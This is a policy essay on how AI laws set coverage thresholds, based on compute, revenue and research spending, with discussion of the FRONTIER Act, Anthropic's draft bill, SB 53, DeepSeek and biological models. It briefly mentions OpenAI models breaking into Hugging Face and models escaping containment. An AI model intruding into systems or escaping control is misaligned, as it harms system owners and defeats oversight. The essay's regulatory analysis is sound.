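Relabelling expenses is easier than splitting the company. A developer could book its researchers under product design or customer support. Ball replied in the 80,000 Hours interview that research spending is tax-deductible, so big American companies already track it. He agreed with the interviewer that they would tend to overstate it. This is a good reason to trust the total but a weaker reason to trust the share for AI, since a company with many kinds of research can claim the full deduction and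 still tell the AI regulator that most of the money went on robots or warehouse software.

### What is hard to count

A dishonest developer is only part of the difficulty. Two honest accountants could disagree about whether the same laboratory has spent $1 billion.

**Bought and rented chips.** Suppose a laboratory buys $2 billion of chips that last five years and spends another $500 million a year on staff, data and power. If the law counts cash, the laboratory's spending is $2.5 billion in the first year and $500 million in each of the next four. If the law follows ordinary accounting, which spreads the cost of equipment over its life, the laboratory's spending is $900 million every year and it is never covered. A rival with the same other expenses that rents the same computing for $600 million a year spends $1.1 billion and is always covered. Anthropic's 2025 wording would have counted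 the purchase as capital spending, but its 2026 wording drops that phrase. The distinction matters because computing makes up most of AI companies' expenses, according to an Epoch AI analysis that *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites.

A cloud company may invest in a laboratory by giving it credits for computing time instead of cash. Suppose the laboratory uses 400 million chip-hours in a year, which is about 46,000 chips running constantly. That computing time is worth $1.2 billion at a list price of $3 per chip-hour, or $800 million at a negotiated price of $2. A law that counted only cash would leave it out entirely. The best rule is probably to value credits at what a large customer would have paid, and to require the cloud company to report the hours, since it has the records and less reason than the laboratory to misstate them.

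**Joint ventures.** Two companies each spend $700 million on their own AI research and own half of a venture that spends $800 million. Both parents are covered whether each must count all of the venture's spending, for a total of $1.5 billion, or half of it, for a total of $1.1 billion. But if the law counts only companies in which a parent has majority control, neither parent counts the venture, and all three companies stay below the threshold. The 25% rule from banking would prevent this. It would also treat a passive investor with a 25% stake as a parent, so the law should put the duty to report on whichever company trains the models.

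**Foreign parents.** A foreign developer might spend $3 billion at home and $50 million on an American office. Counting only American spending would exempt it, so the test has to use the whole group's worldwide spending. But this removes most of the support for the argument from tax records, because American tax authorities don't see the full accounts of a foreign group. Money also buys different amounts of research in different countries. If engineers cost half as much and a government supplies cheap electricity, a laboratory can spend less than $1 billion on research that would cost $1.5 billion in the United States.

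Research spending can be hard to separate from other spending because a developer may use the same chips for training at night and for answering customers by day. If its computing bill is $1.6 billion, attributing 60% to research gives $960 million, and attributing 65% gives $1.04 billion. Failed training runs raise the same difficulty here as they do in counting compute under the EU's AI Act.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all of a project's costs, including discarded work, because developers could otherwise hide a large part of what they do. The paper would exclude only pre-existing open resources and activities whose sole purpose is to reduce risks to society. Excluding safety work is attractive because developers would then have no reason to cut their safety teams to get under a threshold. But much safety research also makes models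 more useful, so developers and regulators would argue about what qualifies. The itemised accounts the paper recommends would at least let a regulator see what a developer had left out.

These problems affect developers that spend between perhaps $700 million and $1.5 billion. A company that spends $10 billion could not plausibly get under the threshold through accounting choices. In this respect spending is a better trigger than training compute, because the leading developers' own models can fall on either side of a compute threshold.

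### Four developers and four triggers

Four invented companies illustrate the differences between the triggers. The first is a large technology company that already dominates its market. The second is a well-funded laboratory that does only research. The third is an open-weight developer that trains good models cheaply, and its latest model is as good at hacking as the best models of a year ago. The fourth is a retailer that has trained one large general-purpose model to advise its shoppers, and tests show that the model is mediocre at everything else.

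| | Large incumbent | Laboratory with no revenue | Open-weight developer | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 8 × 10^26 FLOP | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Annual revenue | $300 billion | None | $40 million | $60 billion |
| Annual AI research spending | $30 billion | $1.4 billion | $150 million | $200 million |
| Monthly EU users of its AI service | 200 million | None | 3 million | 10 million |

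Here is whom each trigger would cover:

| Trigger | Large incumbent | Laboratory with no revenue | Open-weight developer | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More than 10^26 FLOP and $500 million revenue | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| More than $1 billion AI research spending | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| At least 45 million users | Yes | No | No | No |

All four triggers cover the incumbent. If the aim is to learn about dangerous models, a good trigger would also cover the laboratory and the open-weight developer, but not the retailer.

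The combination of compute and revenue does worst. It misses both of the developers that matter and covers the retailer because of its non-AI revenue. SB 53 softens this result a little, because the laboratory would still have its basic duties. The user threshold misses the same two developers but doesn't cover the retailer, provided the law counts only people who use the AI service. If it counted everyone who visits the shop, as the European Commission did with Zalando, the retailer could be covered too.

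The spending trigger classifies three of the four cases correctly. It covers the laboratory, which is the strongest argument for using spending instead of revenue, but it misses the open-weight developer. Anthropic's June 2026 test produces the same result in all four cases.

The 10^25 threshold also gets three right, and it is the only one that covers the open-weight developer. It wrongly includes the retailer, though under the EU's rules the retailer could at least try to show that its model lacks the relevant capabilities. But if the open-weight developer had trained its model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, all four triggers would have missed it. The table also contains only one retailer, whereas a real threshold of 10^25 would cover many similar companies as computing gets cheaper.

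Any spending threshold low enough to cover the open-weight developer would also cover the retailer, because the retailer spends more on its mediocre model than the open-weight developer spends on its dangerous one. AB 1's figure of $100 million, for example, would put both in the upper tier. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that if dangerous capabilities spread to developers well behind the frontier, a trigger like theirs will still be necessary but may not be enough.

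## The 2026 federal proposals and the dispute over start-ups

Congress has not passed a law like SB 53, but in July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which sorts developers partly by what they spend on AI. A rival text, which Anthropic had been circulating to congressional offices, leaked in October. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said Anthropic's text would burden start-ups, while safety advocates said it was too weak.

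### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) starts from SB 53's compute threshold, then divides the developers above it by revenue and spending together. The financial figures are totals for the past 36 months and include affiliates.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report on each new or substantially modified frontier model; incident reports within 72 hours |
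| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Also a public safety framework, a yearly outside audit of whether the developer follows it, registration, and a confidential summary of risks from internal use every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Also an assessment by a licensed outside evaluator at least every six months, with a redacted version made public |

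Spread over three years, $1 billion is about $333 million a year, a third of the yearly figure that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested. The bill tests each developer's totals on the first day of every month, and a new large developer has 90 days to publish its framework. A fast-growing laboratory would therefore face its full duties about three months after crossing the threshold, compared with up to a year under SB 53.

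The three-year window also solves most of the problem of bought and rented chips. The bill counts spending when a developer pays or owes it, regardless of how the developer accounts for it. In the earlier example, a laboratory buys $2 billion of chips and spends another $500 million a year. It spends $3.5 billion over the first three years and $1.5 billion over the next three, so it stays above the threshold throughout.

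The revenue minimum is a mistake. A laboratory must pass both financial tests to count as large, so one that has spent $4 billion on research but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, even though it can afford to write a safety framework. The minimum is low, so few laboratories would fall below it, but those few might be keeping all their models in-house, where outsiders know least about them.

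The definition of an affiliate also needs fixing. It covers companies that control one another "through an intermediary" but, unlike a normal definition, does not mention direct control. Read literally, it leaves out a parent company that owns its AI laboratory directly. A court might well read it more broadly, but a developer that wanted to split itself up could argue for the literal reading.

Developers in the lowest tier would owe little more than they owe under SB 53. Their report on a new model must include any catastrophic risk assessments made under the developer's safety framework. Only large developers must have a framework, so a small developer could truthfully report that it had made no such assessments.

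Incident reporting would improve much more. Loss of control of a frontier model would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, as would theft of a model's weights. If the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face took more than 10^26 operations to train, OpenAI would probably have had to report the intrusion within 72 hours.

Unlike SB 53, the bill would also let the government fine small frontier developers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A developer with $20 million in annual revenue could in theory owe all of it after withholding a report for 20 days. A court would be unlikely to impose that, but a maximum that scaled with revenue would work better for developers of every size.

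Representative Scott Franklin, quoted by Representative Obernolte's office, says the bill covers only a "handful of companies" and spares start-ups because it ties coverage to AI spending. Only the upper two tiers have a spending test. The lowest tier spares start-ups for now only because few of them can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations.

### What the bill would do to state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers regarding outside auditing, incident reporting, and transparency about catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, which could also be affected. States would keep their child protection laws and their general consumer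 and criminal laws.

The ban on state rules covers many more developers than the federal duties do. It protects anyone who "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" an AI model, with no minimum size. A developer whose largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train would have no federal disclosure duties, and no state could impose any on it in those three areas. California could not enforce AB 1, which has a lower compute threshold, against that developer.

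Large companies could also use this gap. A company is a frontier developer only if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A company that spent $20 billion on AI but kept every model below that figure would avoid all three tiers, because the bill considers spending only for frontier developers.

The bill also requires a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to review the thresholds at least every two years. The Under Secretary could raise them by regulation, but only Congress could lower them. The review would have to take account of more efficient training methods, which is odd because efficiency is the main reason to lower a compute threshold. The Under Secretary could conclude that the threshold had become too high to cover dangerous models but have no power to lower it.

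Congress could remove most of the problem by overriding state disclosure rules only for developers that owe the federal disclosures. Large developers would still have a single national standard, and states could decide what to require of other developers.

Trahan may already have accepted something like this. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by November 20 she had released an updated version with a "federal floor" and a new category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself. A floor normally lets states require more than federal law does. If this one applies to disclosure, it closes most of the gap.

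The House referred the original bill to two committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Bills that Congress hasn't passed lapse when its term ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses (Parekh, *AI*, 2026), which should help the version with a floor.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's June blueprint proposes a different route to a national standard, "reverse federalism", in which Congress writes recent and pending state laws into federal law. This would make compliance easy for developers that already follow the state laws. But if Congress also copied SB 53's revenue test, a laboratory with heavy spending and no sales would have only basic duties nationwide.

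### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's text is an unfinished 37-page draft, last edited on September 29. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it has no sponsor or bill number, its findings section is empty, and several penalties and deadlines are blank or in brackets. The draft does not mention Anthropic, but Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, has confirmed that it came from the company.

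The draft defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. Anyone who has trained such a model, or begun to, is a frontier developer. A $500 million revenue test divides these developers into two tiers. Outside evaluators would grade the most powerful models every 180 days, and developers would publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents within days.

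The draft would override state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). States would lose power over much the same subjects under the FRONTIER Act.

This is a more serious loss under Anthropic's draft because federal rules would be harder to improve. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could therefore strengthen the rules. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and review them every year. That would also address a weakness of SB 53, which lets developers promise very little, although it binds them to what they do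 promise.

Hashim's other complaint about disclosure is that evaluators could certify themselves under Anthropic's draft, whereas the FRONTIER Act would license those who assess the very large developers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering cheap audits that cause developers little trouble. The government would learn very little from such audits. Hashim does think the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security and on models that escape containment.

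### Whether the draft would sweep in start-ups

Sacks objects to the compute threshold. In an October post, he wrote that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On November 30, he added that 10^25 FLOPs is about a hundredth of the compute behind leading models and that rich laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than small firms, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

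"Most of Silicon Valley" is a big exaggeration if only companies that train their own large models are counted. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 165 models worldwide will exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028. Many of those models will belong to the same few developers.

But their forecast leaves out models that other companies have modified, and those could make Sacks right. The draft counts compute from the original training run together with compute from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modification". If a start-up downloads an open-weight model that took 3 × 10^25 operations and spends $5,000 fine-tuning it to answer questions about insurance, the model's total compute is still above 10^25. Whether the start-up is a frontier developer depends on whether a court would say it "trained" the model. If so, thousands of small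 firms are covered.

Congress could avoid this, and exempt the insurance start-up, by counting only the compute that each company uses itself or by adopting something like the EU's one-third rule for modified models.

Sacks's word "eventually" is also fair. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10^25 run cost about $7 million in 2024, and as prices fall, many firms will be able to afford one. A fixed threshold of 10^25 would then cover firms well behind the frontier unless somebody raised it.

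How much this matters to a start-up depends on what developers below $500 million in revenue would have to do. In Rijo's summary, the safety plans, incident reports and paid evaluations apply to "the biggest AI labs". Anthropic's June framework, which the draft turns into legal language, also exempts developers below its financial thresholds. Both suggest that the draft's expensive duties apply only to the upper tier. If so, the cost to start-ups is small.

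The table shows how the burden on a start-up would differ under three possible versions of the lower tier. The start-up has trained one model with 10^25 operations for $7 million, and the costs are invented.

| What the start-up must do | Yearly cost | Cost as a share of the training run |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a short report and report any incidents | $20,000 | 0.3% |
| Also write a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks | $2 million | 29% |
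| Also pay for two outside evaluations at $1 million each | $4 million | 57% |

If start-ups owed the duties in the top row, Sacks's objection would fail, because no serious AI company would change its plans over $20,000. If they owed those in the bottom row, he would be right, and some would stop training at 9 × 10^24 operations to avoid the law. Congress should therefore state that a start-up below the revenue line owes only the short report and the incident reports. This would not weaken Anthropic's proposal if the lower tier was meant to be light.

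The gap between 10^25 operations and leading models is also narrower than Sacks suggests, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26. A threshold of 10^25 would probably bring many of them under the duties that apply to individual models, so it would be useful even if no start-up ever crossed it.

Congress could apply the 10^25 threshold to large developers' models and a higher threshold to everyone else's. A company spending billions would then have to report on its efficient models, while a start-up with a model of the same size would not. This would miss some capable models from small developers, but it would answer Sacks's objection without exempting large developers' models.

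### Anthropic's reply

Cimino replied publicly in October, and *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of his reply. Cimino said that congressional offices had asked what Anthropic's framework would look like as a bill, and that the company had shared the result with a few of them. He did not include the burden on start-ups among the four main criticisms he named, which were the override of state law, the procedure for blocking a model, the level of harm that counts as catastrophic, and updates.

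His firmest promise was to revise the wording on state law. He said that any override should be narrow, "even scalpel-like", and justified only by a very strong federal standard. Anthropic would clarify that states could still set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. But he still favoured common federal standards for publishing test results and reporting incidents, so this revision would not restore states' power over disclosure.

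Cimino was more open to revisiting the level of harm that counts as a catastrophe. The draft copies the casualty and damage figures from California's definition, and he agreed that it was probably time to look at them again. Mowshowitz, who considers the promised changes inadequate, thinks the figures were always a compromise and that the incidents of 2026 have strengthened the case for lowering them. The figures could matter as much for disclosure as the compute threshold, because near misses like the one at Hugging Face fall far below them.

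On December 7, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he hadn't read the draft himself, that his team had gone further than intended by producing a complete document, and that the draft's language on state law was too broad. He also said the company's position on regulation had not changed, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

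### Regulatory capture in both directions

Sacks's objection stems from a suspicion of regulatory capture, in which companies shape their industry's rules to serve themselves. A large laboratory might gladly accept a new duty that costs it a tiny share of its revenue if the same expense keeps a small competitor from growing.

The suspicion that Anthropic wants to burden its rivals rests on the cost premise, so anyone who accepts that premise as a reason to exempt small firms should take the suspicion seriously. But it fits a law with no exemption much better than it fits Anthropic's proposals, all of which have used financial thresholds to exempt smaller firms. The 10^25 threshold would also subject Anthropic's own models to duties that SB 53 does not impose. If Anthropic wanted only to burden its rivals, it would have left the compute threshold unchanged and dropped the revenue test.

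Safety advocates suspect the opposite kind of capture. Hashim thinks the draft reads as if Anthropic's business interests had won out over its concern for safety. Weak evaluators, an override of state law and a fixed federal standard would all help a large laboratory. This criticism is hard to reconcile with Sacks's, because if Bullock is right that evaluators will compete to offer cheap, undemanding audits, even a start-up that had to buy one wouldn't pay much.

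High thresholds can serve private interests as well as low ones can. Developers just below the threshold avoid the cost of disclosure, which also benefits their investors. Sacks is a venture capitalist, so he has an interest in the outcome, as Anthropic does. If the threshold is too high, the public loses reports that developers would otherwise have written, and that loss is harder to see than a start-up's compliance bill.

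The FRONTIER Act would be particularly exposed to this kind of pressure because it would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. An Under Secretary who raised the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 would release every developer in between from its federal duties, and states would still be unable to impose replacements. The bill does require a public explanation and says that the thresholds should cover developers that pose catastrophic risk, so a court might strike down an increase that blatantly favored developers. Letting officials lower the thresholds too would be a better safeguard, since companies that asked for a review would then risk getting a lower threshold.

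Companies' motives are therefore a poor guide to where the threshold should be. Every company that comments on a threshold has an interest in where it is set, but its argument may still be correct. A better test is which developers a proposal would release from disclosure altogether, and whether anyone else could then require them to disclose. The July version of the FRONTIER Act does badly on that test, despite its stronger duties for the largest developers.

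### Defining the frontier by capability

Sacks and Anthropic disagree about a size threshold, though neither thinks size measures danger directly. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, would instead define covered models by their capabilities and have a federal body keep the definition up to date. A start-up with a large but not very capable model would then have no disclosure duties, and more efficient training methods wouldn't make the definition obsolete.

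A federal body could also respond faster than Congress. If models became able to run long cyberattacks without help, the body could add a test for that ability within months. But developers would face uncertainty, because they often can't predict before training what a model will be able to do. New tools can also make a released model more capable, so an exempt model might lose its exemption within a few months.

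The most serious worry, which Ball and Ramakrishnan raised, is that developers would avoid looking for dangerous capabilities. A simple mathematical model shows how strong this incentive is and who would feel it most. Let *T* be the cost of a test, *V* the value of the result to the developer (who could, for instance, fix a problem before release), *K* the cost of the disclosure duties, and *p* the developer's estimate of the chance that the test will find a dangerous capability.

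If the duties depend on size, the developer owes *K* whatever the test finds, so it runs the test when

V > T

If the duties apply only once a test has found a dangerous capability, the developer also risks bringing them on itself. It runs the test when

V > T + p·K

Suppose a test costs $200,000, the result is worth $500,000 to the developer, and the duties that apply if the test finds danger cost $2 million. A developer that sees a 5% chance of danger expects to pay $300,000, so it tests. One that sees a 50% chance expects to pay $1.2 million, so it doesn't. The break-even point is 15%. The developers with the most reason to suspect their models therefore stop testing, unless the result is worth much more to them as the chance of danger rises.

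The law can reverse this incentive by treating a model as dangerous until a test clears it. A developer that doesn't test then owes the full *K*, so it runs the test when

V + (1 − p)·K > T

With the same numbers, the developer that sees a 50% chance that its model is dangerous gains $1.5 million from a $200,000 test. Even a developer that is certain its model is dangerous would test, because the result is worth more to it than the test costs.

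Developers would then be tempted instead to run a weak test that finds nothing. A federal body would have to choose the tests and either run them itself or approve the people who do. The evaluators' standards matter most here, because an evaluator that competes by being lenient could clear a dangerous model and end its developer's duties.

The government can't presume that every model is dangerous, so it needs an easy way to choose which models to test. Compute is the obvious candidate, and the EU's AI Act already uses it roughly this way.

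A federal law could improve on the EU's version by offering a standard test once the model exists, so that developers wouldn't have to argue from forecasts. For a start-up that spent $7 million on a training run, a $200,000 test would add about 3% to the cost. If the model proved mediocre, the start-up would have no further duties. If it proved dangerous, Sacks's objection would no longer apply, because the danger would justify regulating the model.

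## Small developers with dangerous models

Testing can determine whether a start-up's model is dangerous, but under most size thresholds nobody has to test a small developer's model. Critics therefore argue that these rules exempt some of the developers that regulators most need to hear from, and they usually cite DeepSeek as an example.

### What DeepSeek's cheap models cost

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund. In December 2024 it released V3, an open-weight language model that did about as well on many tests as the leading American models of the time. DeepSeek's technical report put the cost of training at $5.576 million, for 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The standard formula, counting only the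 parameters in use, gives

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the EU's upper threshold and about a thirtieth of California's.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it made by training V3 with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding, four months after OpenAI first showed o1 publicly. DeepSeek later reported in *Nature* that turning V3 into R1 took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental price. That is about 5% of the chip-hours V3 took, well below the outside estimate of a fifth given earlier.

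Both figures exclude most of the cost of reaching a final training run. DeepSeek said the V3 total excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. R1's $294,000 also excludes the cost of V3 itself, and neither figure includes salaries or chip purchases. Dario Amodei's January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion, and argued that its total spending was not vastly different from that of American laboratories. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter export controls, which is reason for some caution about his estimate.

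If he was even roughly right, DeepSeek was not a small developer, although its training run was small. A trigger based on the company's spending might have covered it, whereas thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP would both have missed V3 and R1. Developers that build on DeepSeek's work are a bigger worry. DeepSeek published V3's weights and explained its methods, so another company could add its own reinforcement learning for a few hundred thousand dollars without repeating the research.

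As of late 2026, the best open-weight models come from Chinese developers and trail the best closed models by months. Judging by DeepSeek's and Alibaba's scores in the 2025 transparency index, these developers tell the public little about risk.

### Claude models below the threshold

Some of the most capable closed models are also below California's threshold. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, many took "considerably less", and the count includes reinforcement learning.

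SB 53 may still cover Anthropic, even though many of its models fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Under the definition that the National Law Review summarises, a developer needs only one model above that threshold to count as a frontier developer. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that Kaplan's wording leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have exceeded it.

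Two hypothetical developers illustrate the difference. Both earn over $500 million a year and sell the same model, which took 6 × 10^25 operations to train and is very good at finding software flaws. Only one of them has also trained a larger model, using 2 × 10^26 operations.

The developer with the larger model must publish a safety framework, but neither that framework nor the reports on new models and incidents have to cover the smaller model. The other developer has no disclosure duties. The law therefore requires neither developer to disclose anything about the smaller model, which both of them sell.

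Legislators could fix the first case by requiring a covered developer's reports to include any of its models that is about as capable as its frontier models. This would add little work, because large developers already test such models for their own purposes. The second case is harder to fix, because lowering the threshold far enough to cover that developer would also cover others whose models are harmless.

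Kaplan's disclosure should affect California's first review of its definitions, which is due by January 1, 2027. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the review should keep the term "frontier developer" applying to developers "themselves at the frontier" of AI development. If models below 10^26 have advanced the frontier, the current threshold no longer reliably identifies those developers, and the department has good reason to recommend a lower one. But the same wording gives it little reason to recommend covering a developer whose dangerous model is a year behind the frontier.

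Outsiders are also bad at guessing which models are above the threshold. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute used for Claude models have typically been too high. Forecasts of how many models will cross 10^26 rest partly on estimates like these, so they may be too high as well.

### How developers get more from less compute

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress, meaning better designs and training methods. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* puts the share at perhaps 60% or 80%. To measure this progress, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many benchmarks into a single scale so they could compare models that were not tested on the same benchmarks. They estimate that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

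At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in

t = ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years

A capability that requires 10^26 FLOP in December 2026 would therefore require 10^25 by about spring 2028. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the same tenfold drop would take 2.1 years.

Computing is also getting cheaper. If operations per dollar keep doubling every 2.1 years, the cost of reaching a given capability falls about 8.3-fold a year. The table starts from the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for a training run of 10^26 operations at 2024 prices.

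| Years from the start | Compute for the same capability | Cost of the training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | $70 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | $8.4 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | $1 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP | $120,000 |

CNAS, a Washington think tank, had earlier forecast that the cost would fall about 1,000-fold in five years, or about fourfold a year. Even at that rate, the $70 million run would cost about $1 million after three years.

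The table probably exaggerates how fast small developers will catch up. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new techniques help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a technique makes a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient but one of 10^20 FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient. A developer working at small scale would therefore gain less than the sixfold average.

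Developers also keep many techniques secret, and discovering them is expensive. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A 10^26 run at the 2024 price would cost less than 1% of that. Much of the rest pays for running models for customers, but some pays for the experiments that make the final run so efficient. A small developer could afford the run long before it could afford the experiments, so its ability to build a dangerous model depends a lot on whether the results leak or somebody publishes them.

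Small developers would not necessarily lack chips. The leading American labs together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

Distillation lets a developer benefit from another company's research without knowing how it was done. DeepSeek used R1 to produce about 800,000 training examples, then trained smaller open models from Alibaba and Meta on them. One of these smaller models, with 32 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests. Producing such examples is also getting cheaper. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) calculates that the cost of reaching a given score on one broad set of tests has been falling by a median factor of 73 a year.

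Reinforcement learning weakens the link between compute and capability in another way, because a small amount of it can add a lot of capability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. The timing doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the speedup, but R1 also suggests it did, since 5% more chip-hours turned an ordinary language model into a rival to o1.

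A developer can also make up for less training by having a model generate more text before it answers, and training thresholds don't count this extra work. Ruiloba Portilla finds that, on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about a tenth as much compute can match larger ones, but they needed 1.6 million tokens where the larger models needed 111,300. He describes the general trade-off as about a 25-fold increase (1.4 orders of magnitude) in this work for each tenfold reduction in training, though the token counts here differ only 14-fold.

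But someone with a small model can't simply pay for enough tokens to make it equal a frontier model. Past some point, more tokens stop helping, and in Ruiloba Portilla's data, models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. When he compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, the larger one gained about five times as much from each extra token on a hard test of scientific programming. The most dangerous tasks, such as planning a long cyberattack, are likely to be hard in a similar way.

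A small model may be more dangerous than its developer thinks, because the attacker decides how much compute to use. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that most tests of AI agents limit how much compute the agents can use, and that raising the limit changes the capability measured. If a law lets a start-up clear its model with a standard test, the test should give the model as much compute as a determined attacker would. Otherwise the start-up could honestly but wrongly report that its model is safe.

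A measure that accounts for better algorithms could in principle replace compute thresholds. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories pace their work by *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before later training stages. A developer with a better algorithm reaches a lower loss with the same compute, so a threshold based on loss wouldn't go out of date as algorithms improve. But Kaplan, responding to Pachocki, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. V3 and R1 would have the same loss because they come from the same pretraining run, though R1 is much better at mathematics. Loss would therefore be a poor way to find small developers that had improved somebody else's model.

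### Biological models and laboratories without revenue

Specialised biological models pose a different problem because they may be dangerous without being good at anything else. In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released Evo 2, an open model that analyses and generates DNA sequences. It has 40 billion parameters, and the institute and its partners trained it on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of genetic code. By the same formula as before, training took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a forty-fifth of California's threshold.

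Evo 2's developers tried to limit the danger by leaving the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. Black and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, then trained the open model further on sequences from viruses that infect humans, and recovered some of the ability that the omission was meant to prevent. Predicting how a virus behaves is far from enough to make one, which also takes laboratory skill and equipment. But later in 2025, researchers used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory.

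Lowering a general compute threshold wouldn't necessarily cover a model that handles only DNA. The EU's rules for general-purpose models exclude narrow ones, and SB 53 applies only to foundation models, which must have broad training data and a wide range of uses. A DNA model may fit neither definition, however much compute was used to train it.

The United States briefly had a better rule under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which set the reporting threshold at 10^26 operations for most models but at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 was trained with about 22 times the lower figure. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). A separate threshold for biological models is worth reviving because few organisations train them at that scale and the duty would not affect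 anyone else.

Well-funded laboratories with little revenue are easier to cover. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. At the 2024 price, that would pay for the computing for more than 40 training runs of 10^26 FLOP. Without revenue, the company would have only SB 53's basic duties for such a run.

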